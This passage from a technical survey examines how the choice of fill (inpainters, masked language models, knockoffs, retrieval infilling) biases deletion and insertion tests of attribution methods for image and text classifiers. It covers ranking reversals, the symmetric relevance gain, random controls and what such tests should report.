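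*Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* used Stable Diffusion to replace harbour seals with boats in drone images. In 24 of 44 images, the seal disappeared but no boat appeared. The other 20 contained plausible boats, but the detector labelled half of these images as containing seals. The researchers conclude that the detector confuses the textures and contours of boats with those of seals. However, the inpainter painted each boat into a seal-shaped hole, so mask-shape bias could also explain the result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

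The same study put the original seals on new backgrounds. In some of these, including clouds and a photography studio, the detector labelled parts of the background as seals. The study counted an image as changed only if no detections remained, so a false detection in the background could hide the loss of the real seal. The reported 6.4% rate of suppressed detections may therefore be too low.

### Words that a language model prefers

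A language model may tend to fill the gap with words that carry sentiment or a stereotype. Direct evidence of this in deletion tests is scarce, but an example shows how it could affect them. Suppose a language model completes "The food was ___" with praise 70% of the time and a complaint 30% of the time. A sentiment classifier gives a positive probability of 0.95 with praise and 0.05 with a complaint, so its average over the fills is 0.68. If the original word was praise, replacing it with the fills lowers the positive probability by 0.27 on average. If it was a complaint, the negative probability falls by 0.63, although the classifier relies on the word equally in both reviews.

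This is correct conditional filling if 70% of such reviews really are favourable, but generator bias if the test reviews are evenly split and the language model learned the skew from other texts.

Stereotypes could have a similar effect by making some words easier to predict. *Measuring Social Biases in Masked Language Models by Proxy of Prediction Quality* (2024) masks the words of a sentence one at a time, measures how well the model predicts them, and compares the results for paired sentences about disadvantaged and advantaged groups. A single-word deletion test masks words the same way, and predictable words look less important in it. Suppose that replacing a word with any other lowers a classifier's output by 0.5. If the language model restores the word 60% of the time in a sentence about one group and 20% in a sentence about the other, the output falls by an average of 0.2 in the first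 and 0.4 in the second. The word would look twice as important in the second sentence, even if the classifier treated both groups alike.

The language model's own tendencies affect the replacement less when the rest of the sentence determines the missing word. In one film review from Pham and colleagues, "his" appears on both sides of the gap, and BERT assigns a probability of 0.949 to "he" and only 0.010 to "it". Context often constrains adjectives less. In Harbecke and Alt's example, BERT produced varied replacements for "forced".

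### Changing the generator

One way to check for generator bias is to repeat the experiment with a different generator. Agarwal and Nguyen also tried DeepFill-v2 and report that their overall results did not change significantly. This is weak evidence against generator bias, because the two DeepFill versions are closely related and may share the same biases.

Wen, Madinei and Eckstein (2026), in *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description*, made a larger change. They studied which objects matter most when people and vision-language models, which take images and produce text, describe a scene. Their procedure was as follows:

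1. Remove one object at a time from 307 photographs, giving 1,306 edited images.
2. Collect descriptions of the originals and the edited images from 19 models and 227 people.
3. Turn the descriptions into vectors and measure the average similarity between those of the original and those of the edited image.
4. Score the object's importance as 1 minus that similarity.

The models' choice of most important object matched people's in 57% to 65% of scenes, while two groups of people agreed in 73%. Compared with people, the models gave more weight to objects that were large, central or visually striking, and less to whether the object was a person.

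Wen and colleagues first removed the objects with Nano Banana 2, which they describe as diffusion-based. They then removed all the objects again with MAT, a GAN-based inpainter, and re-evaluated the 19 models. The gap between models and people remained significant for every model, and the four differences in what models and people responded to also remained. This is good evidence that the main findings were not caused by the peculiarities of one generator, especially since MAT sometimes leaves visible artefacts.

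It is weaker evidence about the score of any single object, because errors that differ between images can average out. When Wen and colleagues changed the program that turns descriptions into vectors, they found that the individual scores correlated at about 0.95. They do not report this correlation for the two inpainters. They also do not mention collecting new human descriptions for the MAT images, so the comparison may combine models' responses to one set of images with people's responses to another. They excluded objects covering more than 30% of the image to prevent severe hallucination, whereas many deletion tests remove far more.

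Nano Banana 2 can also change parts of the image outside the mask. In one example, removing a television removed the pink light it cast on the wall. Wen and colleagues found that changes outside the mask were only weakly related to the object's size, with a correlation of −0.17 between size and PSNR. All but one of the models responded to these changes much as people did. A deletion test can avoid such changes by pasting back the original pixels outside the mask, but this would also keep the pink light as a clue to the missing television.

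The seal study compared four inpainters but did not test whether its conclusions depended on the choice. The researchers tried LaMa, FLUX.1-dev, SDXL and Stable Diffusion with various settings and judged the results by eye. LaMa and FLUX.1-dev often produced unrealistic or incomplete fills, and SDXL's quality was inconsistent. The researchers used Stable Diffusion for all later experiments. Removing the seals with this model eliminated every detection in 36 of 44 images, but there is no corresponding figure for the other three inpainters.

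In one case from the seal study, two fills looked alike, but the detector found nothing with one and a seal at 0.45 confidence with the other. The detection threshold was 0.40, so the underlying difference may have been small. Even so, an evaluator who chooses a generator by eye could miss differences that affect the score.

Researchers swap generators less often for text, although Kim and colleagues' scores did change after they trained BERT further on film reviews. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022), a study of hate speech detection, replaced the language model's fills with the MASK token in the same positions. The values changed but the overall trends stayed the same, so the language model's word choices probably did not cause those trends. A comparison with a fixed token does not measure how much results would differ between two language models.

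### Checking fills for invented content

Some checks, such as the one in *OmniPaint* (2025), look for objects directly by dividing the filled image into segments and finding any that lie entirely inside the hole. *OmniPaint* penalizes these segments selectively instead of simply counting them, because segmentation errors can also produce them. It separately scores how well the fill matches the surrounding background.

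Examining the hole only as a whole may not be enough to detect invented objects. *ERASCORE* (2026) separates them from clean fills with an AUC of 0.86 when it examines candidate regions inside the hole, but with an AUC of only 0.48, about the same as guessing, when the whole hole is the only candidate. Local realism is also an unreliable test. When the researchers copied an adjacent block of the photograph into the hole, their patch-level measure penalised the result less than an average real removal, because the copied pixels looked natural up close.

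These checks find recognisable objects, but a texture can be evidence for a class without forming an object. An evaluator could test for such textures by cutting the same holes in unrelated photographs and filling them. If the classifier often predicts "bird" after the inpainter fills bird-shaped holes in pictures of empty sky, but not after it fills square holes of the same size, the inpainter is probably adding bird-like features because of the hole's shape.

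The result of a human check depends on what the annotators are asked. Wen and colleagues asked two annotators whether the target object was gone from each edited image, then reviewed every image that either annotator flagged. An image in which the inpainter had replaced a target chair with a dog would pass this check.

Cohen and colleagues instead check whether the fill caused the change in prediction. They compute a new attribution for the second class and take the set $T'$ of its top-ranked pixels. If $T$ is the corresponding set for the original image and $H$ is the hole, the weight is

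$$w = \frac{|T' \cap (T \cup H)|}{|T'|}$$

A high weight means that most of the evidence for the second class lies in the new content or was already there. But the check relies on the same attribution method that the test evaluates. It also becomes easier to pass as the hole grows. If the three sets are random and each covers a fraction $r$ of the image, the expected weight is $1-(1-r)^2$, or 0.19 when each covers 10% of the image and 0.75 when each covers half.

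### FUD's push away from the predicted class

Zhu and colleagues object that earlier inpainters may add evidence for the class under test. FUD's class term pushes the fill away from the predicted class. This can prevent the problem, but it may introduce other evidence.

They require that the new content should not bring the image closer to a different class. However, the class term does not enforce this. For a standard classifier with raw scores $z_c$ and probabilities $p_c$, the direction that lowers $\log p_y$ is

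$$-\nabla \log p_y = \sum_{c \neq y} p_c \nabla z_c - (1-p_y)\nabla z_y$$

The sum raises the scores of the other classes in proportion to their current probabilities. If the classifier gives "dog" 0.6, "wolf" 0.3 and all other classes 0.1 in total, the update lowers the dog score with a weight of 0.4 and raises the wolf score with a weight of 0.3. The fill may therefore become more like a wolf instead of neutral.

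From visually inspecting example images, Zhu and colleagues report that FUD never painted features of a different class, even with 90% of the image removed. They say this result supports a constraint in their derivation, but that constraint only fixes the kept pixels and does not limit what fills the hole. Visual inspection could also miss adversarial patterns, which can change a classifier's output without looking like anything to a person.

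They acknowledge this risk when explaining why FUD always keeps the important features. If the test kept only the unimportant ones, they write, the class term would "amplify adversarial effects and destabilise the metric". It would then be hard to tell whether a feature was unimportant or the term had created an artefact. Keeping the important features reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the term still acts on the rest, which can be up to 90% of the image.

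*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) started from an entirely black image and optimised a perturbation to make a classifier predict a chosen class. Without constraints, the optimisation succeeded for 92.8% to 100% of the targets on convolutional networks and 99.5% on a small vision transformer. Since the black image contained no evidence, the optimisation must have created the patterns that drove the predictions.

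The adversarial effect is probably weaker in FUD, though the paper does not measure it. FUD's class term pushes the fill away from one class rather than towards a chosen one, the diffusion model pulls the fill back towards realistic images, and in one of the paper's descriptions the term acts only during the last 5% of the steps. Running a second classifier on the same fills could help detect the effect. If only the tested model's confidence drops sharply, an adversarial pattern is a likely cause. Agreement between the two classifiers would be less informative, because adversarial patterns often work on more than one model.

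Comparisons between models are also harder to interpret if the tested model supplies the gradient, because a lower FUD score could mean either that a model's explanations are worse or that its predictions are easier to disrupt.

### Knockoffs

Popescu, Shadaydeh and Denzler (2021), in *Counterfactual Generation with Knockoffs*, look for fills that are realistic but less closely tied to the original content. They borrow knockoffs from statistics, where researchers use them to select relevant variables. A knockoff $\tilde{X}$ of the features $X$ has two properties:

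- **Exchangeability:** swapping any fixed set of features with their knockoffs leaves the joint distribution of $X$ and $\tilde{X}$ unchanged.
- **No added label information:** once $X$ is known, $\tilde{X}$ reveals nothing more about the label.

Exchangeability is attractive for a deletion test because an image with some of its pixels swapped has the same distribution as a real image, provided the pixels are chosen independently of the image. But a deletion test chooses them using an attribution computed from the image, so the swapped images may not be realistic.

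The second property does not make a fill neutral, either. An exact copy of the original satisfies both properties because it adds no information beyond the original. Popescu and colleagues therefore also want the knockoff to be as uncorrelated with the original as possible.

Strongly correlated features limit how far this can go. Take two features with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, and let $a$ be the correlation of each feature with its own knockoff. Exchangeability makes every correlation between different features equal to $\rho$, including those between one feature and the other's knockoff. A variance cannot be negative, so

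$$\operatorname{Var}(X_1 + \tilde{X}_1 - X_2 - \tilde{X}_2) = 4 + 4a - 8\rho \geq 0$$

and $a$ must be at least $2\rho - 1$. For normally distributed features, ordinary conditional filling gives a correlation of $\rho^2$ between the fill and the removed feature. With $\rho = 0.5$, a knockoff can reduce this from 0.25 to 0. With $\rho = 0.9$, about the level of neighbouring pixels, it can only reduce it from 0.81 to 0.80. Knockoffs of single pixels would therefore offer little protection against context leakage in photographs.

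Popescu and colleagues tested knockoffs as part of an attribution method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used a variational autoencoder to replace the pixels one at a time, each time working from the partly replaced image. This produced one complete knockoff image, which they reused for every mask. Reusing it saves computation, but the knockoff depends on the whole original image, including pixels that the test later removes, so the fill can carry information that the kept pixels do not contain.

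Knockoffs were judged by whether the altered image differed from the original and whether the probability of the original class stayed high. The second criterion is meant to measure realism, but it also rewards a fill that restores the class. For example, replacing the original handwritten 3 with a different handwritten 3 would do well on both criteria.

The knockoffs in Popescu and colleagues' work tended to be either typical examples of the original digit or a different digit with a complementary shape. Explanations based on typical examples failed to show which strokes would have to change. Different digits worked better for some classes, such as 3 and 8, which differ by a few strokes. In a deletion test, however, a complementary digit would add evidence for another class. Popescu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave natural images for later.

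## How the filling rule changes which explanation wins

Researchers have found that changing the fill can change the ranking of attribution methods for both text and images. Sometimes the best method under one fill is the worst under another.

### Two tests of input marginalization

Input marginalization averages the classifier's output over BERT's replacements for a word. It did best on Kim and colleagues' own deletion test, in which BERT also filled the gaps. Pham and colleagues repeated that test and added a version that deletes words without replacing them. They compared input marginalization with three simpler methods, which measure how far the log-odds fall when one word is deleted, replaced with PAD, or replaced with UNK. Kim and colleagues had not included plain deletion in their comparison.

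The table gives the area under the probability curve, where lower is better. SST-2 contains sentences and phrases from film reviews, and e-SNLI contains pairs of sentences.

| Data and replacement model | Words in the test | Input marginalization | PAD | UNK | Plain deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | deleted | 0.4732 | 0.4374 | 0.4464 | 0.4241 |
| SST-2, BERT | replaced | 0.4922 | 0.4970 | 0.5047 | 0.5065 |
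| e-SNLI, BERT | deleted | 0.3912 | 0.2798 | 0.3742 | 0.2506 |
| e-SNLI, BERT | replaced | 0.2816 | 0.3240 | 0.3636 | 0.3328 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | deleted | 0.4981 | 0.4524 | 0.4595 | 0.4416 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | replaced | 0.4798 | 0.5037 | 0.5087 | 0.4998 |

Input marginalization came last whenever the test deleted words and first whenever it replaced them. Pham and colleagues added the RoBERTa rows to check whether the result depended on BERT. In those rows, plain deletion's score in the deletion test rose from 0.4241 to 0.4416. Neither the method nor the test uses replacement words, so the classifier probably differed too.

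### Why a shared fill helps a method

The reversal follows from how the methods compute their scores. Plain deletion ranks each word by how far the output falls without it, and a test that deletes words removes the top-ranked word first, so no other method can produce a larger drop at that step. The advantage is only approximate at later steps, because the effect of deleting one word can depend on which others are missing.

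In this invented example, a classifier gives the intact text a probability of 0.90, and two words compete for first place:

| Word | Output after deleting it | Output after BERT replaces it |
|---|---|---|
| "hot" | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| "racing" | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Plain deletion ranks "hot" first, and input marginalization ranks "racing" first. At the first step of a test that deletes words, plain deletion scores 0.50 and input marginalization scores 0.70, where lower is better. If BERT fills the gap instead, the scores are 0.89 and 0.60. Each method beats the other on the test that repeats its own calculation, so neither result is independent evidence that its ranking is right.

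Input marginalization matches the replacement test less closely, because the test inserts only BERT's most likely candidate. Pham and colleagues argue that, in principle, the same bias affects insertion, comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

Ademi, Noppel and Wressnegger (2026), in *POMELO*, found the same pattern in images. They explained a network that classifies hair colour in celebrity portraits, using versions of LIME that filled removed segments with black, grey, the segment's mean colour, blur or the output of a diffusion inpainter. They then ran deletion and insertion tests with each fill, and each version did best in the tests that used its own fill. They hesitate to draw firm conclusions from such scores, but they prefer the inpainted test because it captures interactions between features. That test is also the closest to the generative method they propose.

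The experiment also gives evidence of the black cat problem. When LIME blacked out parts of the portraits, the network's predictions shifted strongly towards black hair.

Input marginalization had no advantage over plain deletion in Pham and colleagues' retraining tests or their comparisons with human annotations. The retraining tests provide only weak evidence that it is worse. The one significant result had a p-value of 0.037, while a simple correction for the six comparisons would require 0.0083 or lower. That comparison also retrained the classifiers on texts with deleted words, which may have favoured plain deletion.

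### Opposite rankings for images

Blücher and colleagues compared integrated gradients, saliency and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. They filled the deleted regions either with patches from random training images or with a diffusion inpainter. The table lists the three methods from best to worst.

| Fill | Most relevant first | Least relevant first |
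|---|---|---|
| Training-image patches | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients |
| Diffusion | LRP, saliency, integrated gradients | Integrated gradients, LRP, saliency |

Changing the fill from training-image patches to diffusion moves integrated gradients from first place to last when the test removes the most relevant patches first, and from last place to first when it removes the least relevant patches first.

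Blücher and colleagues measured how common such disagreements are by ranking five attribution methods and a random ordering on 100 ImageNet images under 40 versions of the test. The versions combined five fills, four patch counts and two ResNet-50 networks. Removing the most relevant patches first produced 17 different rankings across the 40 versions, and removing the least relevant first produced 23. In versions where random removal lowered the output quickly, the random ordering beat established methods in both removal orders.

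The fill caused only part of this variety. A method may be more faithful to one network than to the other, and with 100 images, methods with similar scores can change places by chance. Blücher and colleagues also measured how well each design choice predicted a ranking's similarity to the most common one. For most-relevant-first removal, the correlation was 0.57 for the fill, 0.57 for the number of patches and 0.23 for the network. The correlation for the fill is inflated because fills have no natural order, so the researchers tried every possible order of the five and reported the highest result.

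Switching from one fixed fill to another can also change which explanation wins. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) compared LRP, saliency and KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution from many partly masked copies of the input. On handwritten digits, saliency won with uniform noise, scoring 20.23 against 25.19 for LRP (lower is better). With blur, LRP won, scoring 19.31 against 22.96 for saliency.

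Wickstrøm and colleagues then searched for test settings that favoured each method in turn. They allowed three fills, three patch sizes and two ways of scaling the attributions, all common in published work. On chest X-rays, each of the three methods won in some setting. On ImageNet, saliency won in every setting they reported, though its lead over the second-best method shrank from about 3.8 points to less than half a point. A reader who sees results from only one setting cannot tell whether the researchers tried others first.

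### Combining the two removal orders

Blücher and colleagues propose a score called the symmetric relevance gain (SRG) to reduce this dependence on the fill. Let $A_{\text{most}}$ be the area under the curve when the test removes the most relevant features first, $A_{\text{least}}$ the area in the opposite order, and $A_{\text{random}}$ the average area for random orders. A method's gain over random removal is

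$$G_{\text{most}} = A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{most}} \qquad G_{\text{least}} = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{random}}$$

and the new score adds the two gains:

$$\text{SRG} = G_{\text{most}} + G_{\text{least}} = A_{\text{least}} - A_{\text{most}}$$

A higher SRG is better, and a random ordering scores zero on average. (One equation in the January 2024 preprint labels a high $A_{\text{most}}$ and a low $A_{\text{least}}$ as better, which contradicts the preprint's diagram and its formula for SRG.) When both tests use the same fill, SRG equals the insertion area minus the deletion area.

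The random area, which depends heavily on the fill, cancels out of the sum. The areas lie between 0 and 1, so $G_{\text{most}}$ cannot exceed $A_{\text{random}}$ and $G_{\text{least}}$ cannot exceed $1 - A_{\text{random}}$. If a disruptive fill gives a random area of 0.2, $G_{\text{most}}$ can be at most 0.2 and $G_{\text{least}}$ at most 0.8. If a gentler fill gives a random area of 0.7, the limits are 0.7 and 0.3. Each order therefore separates the methods well only under some fills. Across the 40 versions, the spread between methods correlated with the random area at 0.88 when the most relevant patches were deleted first and at −0.92 when the least relevant were deleted first.

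SRG reduced the number of different rankings to seven, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The scores also varied less across the 40 versions. For LRP, the variance was 0.0110 for $G_{\text{most}}$, 0.0128 for $G_{\text{least}}$ and 0.0005 for SRG. These figures imply a correlation of about −0.98 between the two gains, so a fill that raised one lowered the other by nearly the same amount. Blücher and colleagues conclude in the published version that SRG resolves the disagreement between rankings.

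Steadier rankings are useful, but they could still be wrong in the same way under every fill. Under SRG, an explanation also still has an advantage when it uses the same fill as the test. Blücher and colleagues show this with Shapley values, which average a patch's effect over many combinations of the other patches and need a fill of their own. For four of the five fills, the table shows how far each version fell behind the version whose fill matched the test.

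| Fill used for the Shapley values | Test with mean colour | Test with training patches | Test with histogram | Test with cv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 0 | 0.065 | 0.007 | 0.070 |
| Training patches | 0.001 | 0 | −0.002 | 0.048 |
| Histogram | 0.011 | 0.061 | 0 | 0.062 |
| cv2 | 0.044 | 0.072 | 0.036 | 0 |

Shapley values computed with the same fill as the test won three of the four tests and narrowly lost the fourth. In the cv2 test, Shapley values scored 0.47 with cv2 filling and 0.40 with mean colour, while LRP scored 0.35, so more than half of the cv2 version's lead over LRP came from the choice of fill.

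Blücher and colleagues find it reassuring that even mismatched Shapley values stayed ahead of the other methods, but this result does not hold in every test. With diffusion filling and the most relevant patches removed first, LRP's gain over random removal was 0.21, compared with 0.20 for Shapley values with mean colour. The difference is too small to establish which method is better.

### Why the rankings can still change

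When Picard and colleagues tested SRG on 14,000 explanations, the rankings still depended on the fill. They used only fixed fills, so the experiment does not measure how well SRG reconciles rankings from fixed and generative fills.

The linear model explains why SRG cannot remove all of the dependence. If removing feature $u_j$ at step $j$ lowers the output by $\Delta_{u_j}$, and there are $d$ features, then adding up the outputs in each order and subtracting gives

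$$\sum_{j=1}^{d} (d+1-2j)\,\Delta_{u_j}$$

Dividing by $d$ turns this sum into a difference between areas. Anything that affects both orders equally has disappeared, but the falls $\Delta_{u_j}$ still depend on the fill. In the earlier example with features A, B and C, the falls were 1.6, 1.8 and 2.0 with zeros, and 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 with dataset means. The sums are:

| Ranking | Zeros | Dataset means |
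|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | 0.8 | −2.0 |
| A, B, C | −0.8 | 2.0 |

Even with SRG, the explanation that wins still changes with the fill. SRG corrects for how quickly a fill lowers the model's output in general, but it does not determine whether a feature's importance should be measured against zero, a typical value or whatever a generator would put in its place.

### Language models and retrieval infilling

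Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, tested whether explanations of language models beat random selections of words, and whether the answer depended on the fill. They used seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, 500 texts from each of four English datasets, and two attribution methods, attention weights and gradients. Their test resembles sufficiency because it keeps the most relevant words:

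1. Keep the 20% of tokens that the attribution ranks highest.
2. Delete the other tokens, or replace them with spans of text from other examples in the dataset.
3. Run the model and measure how much of its original score remains.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size.
5. Record the win rate, the percentage of random sets that the attribution beats.

An attribution that is no better than chance wins about 50% of the time. Step 3 uses the ratio

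$$\frac{s(r) - s(\emptyset)}{s(x) - s(\emptyset)}$$

where $s(x)$ is the score for the full text, $s(r)$ the score when only the chosen tokens remain, and $s(\emptyset)$ the score for an empty input. In one of their examples, the scores are 0.78, 0.72 and 0.50, so the chosen words preserve 79% of the model's response. If they beat 46 of the 50 random sets, the win rate is 92%.

Basu and Chakraborty call the replacement option in step 2 retrieval infilling. They filter out words that indicate a label, such as obvious sentiment words in a film review. Retrieval infilling is a form of marginal filling, so it needs no trained generator and cannot reconstruct missing words from the context. But the new spans may contradict the kept words, and they can still contain label clues that the filter did not remove.

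The table shows some of the win rates, in percent. IMDB contains long film reviews.

| Model and dataset | Attribution | Deletion | Retrieval infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Attention | 86.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI | Gradient | 83.7 | 83.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI | Attention | 77.3 | 77.5 |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB | Attention | 71.3 | 91.8 |
| Llama 3.1, IMDB | Attention | 52.5 | 75.3 |
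| GPT-2, IMDB | Attention | 44.0 | 38.3 |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention narrowly beats gradients under deletion. Under retrieval infilling, attention does worse than chance while the gradient result hardly changes, so an evaluator who used only that rule would recommend gradients instead.

Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI is an extreme case. Across the 21 combinations of seven models and three short-text datasets, the median difference for attention was 1.7 percentage points, and deletion was higher in 14 combinations. The mean difference was 4.6 points, but it would be 2.7 without the extreme case.

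Many of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Llama 3.2's 86.4% runs from 82.1% to 90.7%, or about 4 points in either direction. Only seven of the 21 differences are larger than 5 points. Both fills use the same texts, so some of the random error may cancel, but a typical difference of 1.7 points is weak evidence that the fill mattered for the model and dataset in question.

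On the long IMDB reviews, retrieval infilling gave a higher win rate for attention in four of the seven models. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review severely damages the input, while retrieval infilling preserves its length. They truncated each text to 512 tokens, so deletion can turn a review into about 100 disconnected tokens. Text length cannot be the whole explanation, because the other three models showed the opposite.

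Other choices can also reverse which explanation wins. When GPT-2 judged film reviews, attention beat gradients by 10.7 points with a standard prompt but lost by 11.8 points with a shorter one. On German texts, gradients beat attention when the test kept 10% of the tokens but lost when it kept 20%. These experiments either used only deletion or did not report results separately for each filling rule, so adding a second filling rule alone would not have revealed these reversals.

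Basu and Chakraborty argue that agreement between the two fills is good evidence of faithfulness. They cite four reviews in which gradients ranked an uninformative word such as "a" above the words that express the sentiment, and both fills gave a win rate of zero. Four selected examples are too few to establish the rule, and two fills could agree because they share a flaw. Still, a conclusion that holds under two very different fills has been tested more thoroughly than one that holds under deletion alone.

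Human annotations cannot settle which explanation is better when the fills give different results. In the three models that Basu and Chakraborty checked, the correlation between an explanation's win rate and its overlap with human annotations was below 0.04 in absolute value.

### What random controls cancel

A random control is masked in the same way as the explanation. Suppose that greying out 20 patches of an image lowers the output by 0.25 because the image looks strange. Losing the evidence in those patches lowers it by a further 0.20 if the attribution chose them and 0.05 if they were chosen at random. The total drops are 0.45 and 0.30. The 0.25 cancels when we subtract them, and the remaining 0.15 is due to the extra evidence that the attribution found.

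This calculation works only if the fill disturbs the model equally for the explanation and the random control. Random patches are usually scattered, while the patches an attribution ranks highest may form one connected area. If scattering causes an extra drop of 0.10, the random control's total drop becomes 0.40, and the measured advantage shrinks to 0.05. Wang and Wang found this kind of disturbance when they scattered Grad-CAM's highest-ranked pixels. A random control also helps little when the fill pushes nearly every output to zero, because the explanation and the random selection then get almost the same score.

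An experiment by Basu and Chakraborty suggests that the control can fail badly for some fills. They tested GPT-2 on 100 film-review texts, with these win rates:

| Fill | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| UNK | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| PAD | 13.4% | 21.6% |

They attribute the low win rates to degenerate outputs, because left-to-right models have not learned to handle mask tokens. But if UNK and PAD disturbed the model equally whichever words remained, the effect would cancel out and should not push the win rates far below 50%, so it must depend on which words the test keeps. Ties may also contribute, since the win rate counts a tie as a loss.

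Random controls do not cancel three other problems:

- A method that shares the test's fill keeps its advantage, because a random ordering has no fill of its own.
- Context leakage depends on how predictable the removed features are. If an attribution chooses features that the generator can easily restore, it can look no better than random even when the model relies on them.
- A control answers the same question as the test it belongs to. The 44-point difference for Llama 3.2 remained although both win rates were already relative to random sets.

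Some controls match the pattern of removal more closely. Jain and colleagues compared each explanation with another network's explanation for the same photograph, which removes similar kinds of regions. An evaluator could also remove regions of the same size and shape at random positions in the image. If removing the original region lowers the output no more than these random removals do, the shape of the gap may be causing the fall.

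Controls are valuable even when they cancel only part of the error. Under deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and attribution method had win rates below 50%, most of them for gradients. Basu and Chakraborty call all 18 anti-faithful, meaning worse than random, but that label is too strong for the nine between 45% and 50%, which are close to chance. Still, an attribution at chance level is hardly more useful than one slightly below it, and raw deletion scores would not have shown either problem.

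The number of random sets also limits what an evaluator can conclude about a single text. With 50 sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/51, or about 0.02. Basu and Chakraborty use a correction for multiple tests that allows a 10% rate of false discoveries. With 500 texts, that correction could mark either none or at least 99 of them as significant. Fifty sets are enough to estimate an average win rate, but an evaluator needs more to make claims about individual explanations.

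### What to report about a deletion test

Published benchmarks often describe the attribution methods in detail and give the fill only a few words. A reader needs the following information to judge or repeat the comparison:

- **The filling rule.** For a fixed value, this includes the exact value and whether the evaluator inserted it before or after preprocessing. The report should also name any attribution method that uses the same fill.
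- **The generator and its training data.** The version, settings, prompt and any class label or guidance can all change the content of the gaps. The training data show whether the generator has learned from the same images or texts as the tested model.
- **The number of samples per step.** The report should state whether the evaluator averaged the probabilities before or after converting them to another score, and how the random seeds were chosen.
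- **Both removal orders.** Separate results are more informative than SRG alone, because the same difference can come from good performance in either order. Both curves should use the same fill, patch size and share of features removed.
- **A random ordering.** Its score should appear beside those of the attribution methods, with a measure of how much it varies between images.
- **A second filling rule of another kind.** Black and grey are too similar for this purpose. For images, an evaluator could pair a mean colour with a diffusion inpainter, and for text, plain deletion with a masked language model.

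The random ordering adds relatively little computation because its masks do not depend on the attribution method, so all methods can share it. An average over many images usually needs only a few random orders per image.

A second fill is less practical if it uses a slow generator. An evaluator can run the fast fill on the whole benchmark and the slow one on a random subset, if the subset is large enough to distinguish between the leading methods. The evaluator should choose both fills before seeing any results, because otherwise the second one gives them another chance to pick a favourable setting.

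Wickstrøm and colleagues suggest ranking the methods under every reasonable setting and averaging the ranks. This makes it harder to promote a method by choosing one convenient fill. Across their four datasets, LRP had an average rank of 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and saliency 0.41 (lower is better). But the standard deviations were between 0.14 and 0.31, so the first two methods were practically tied.

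An average rank also depends on which settings the evaluator includes. If nine of ten fills are fixed colours or noise, they can largely determine the average, even though the single generative fill may measure something different. Evaluators should therefore report the ranking for each setting beside the average. Shared benchmarks could make such comparisons easier. In *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, Duan, Li and colleagues present Meta-Rank, an open platform that evaluates eight attribution methods on six network architectures and four datasets.

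When two fills give different winners, the evaluator should report the disagreement and limit the claim to the conditions tested. For the first image comparison, the evaluator could say that, of the three methods, integrated gradients ranked first with training-image patches and last with diffusion when the most relevant patches were removed first. Calling the winner under either fill "the most faithful" would hide that the result depends on the fill.
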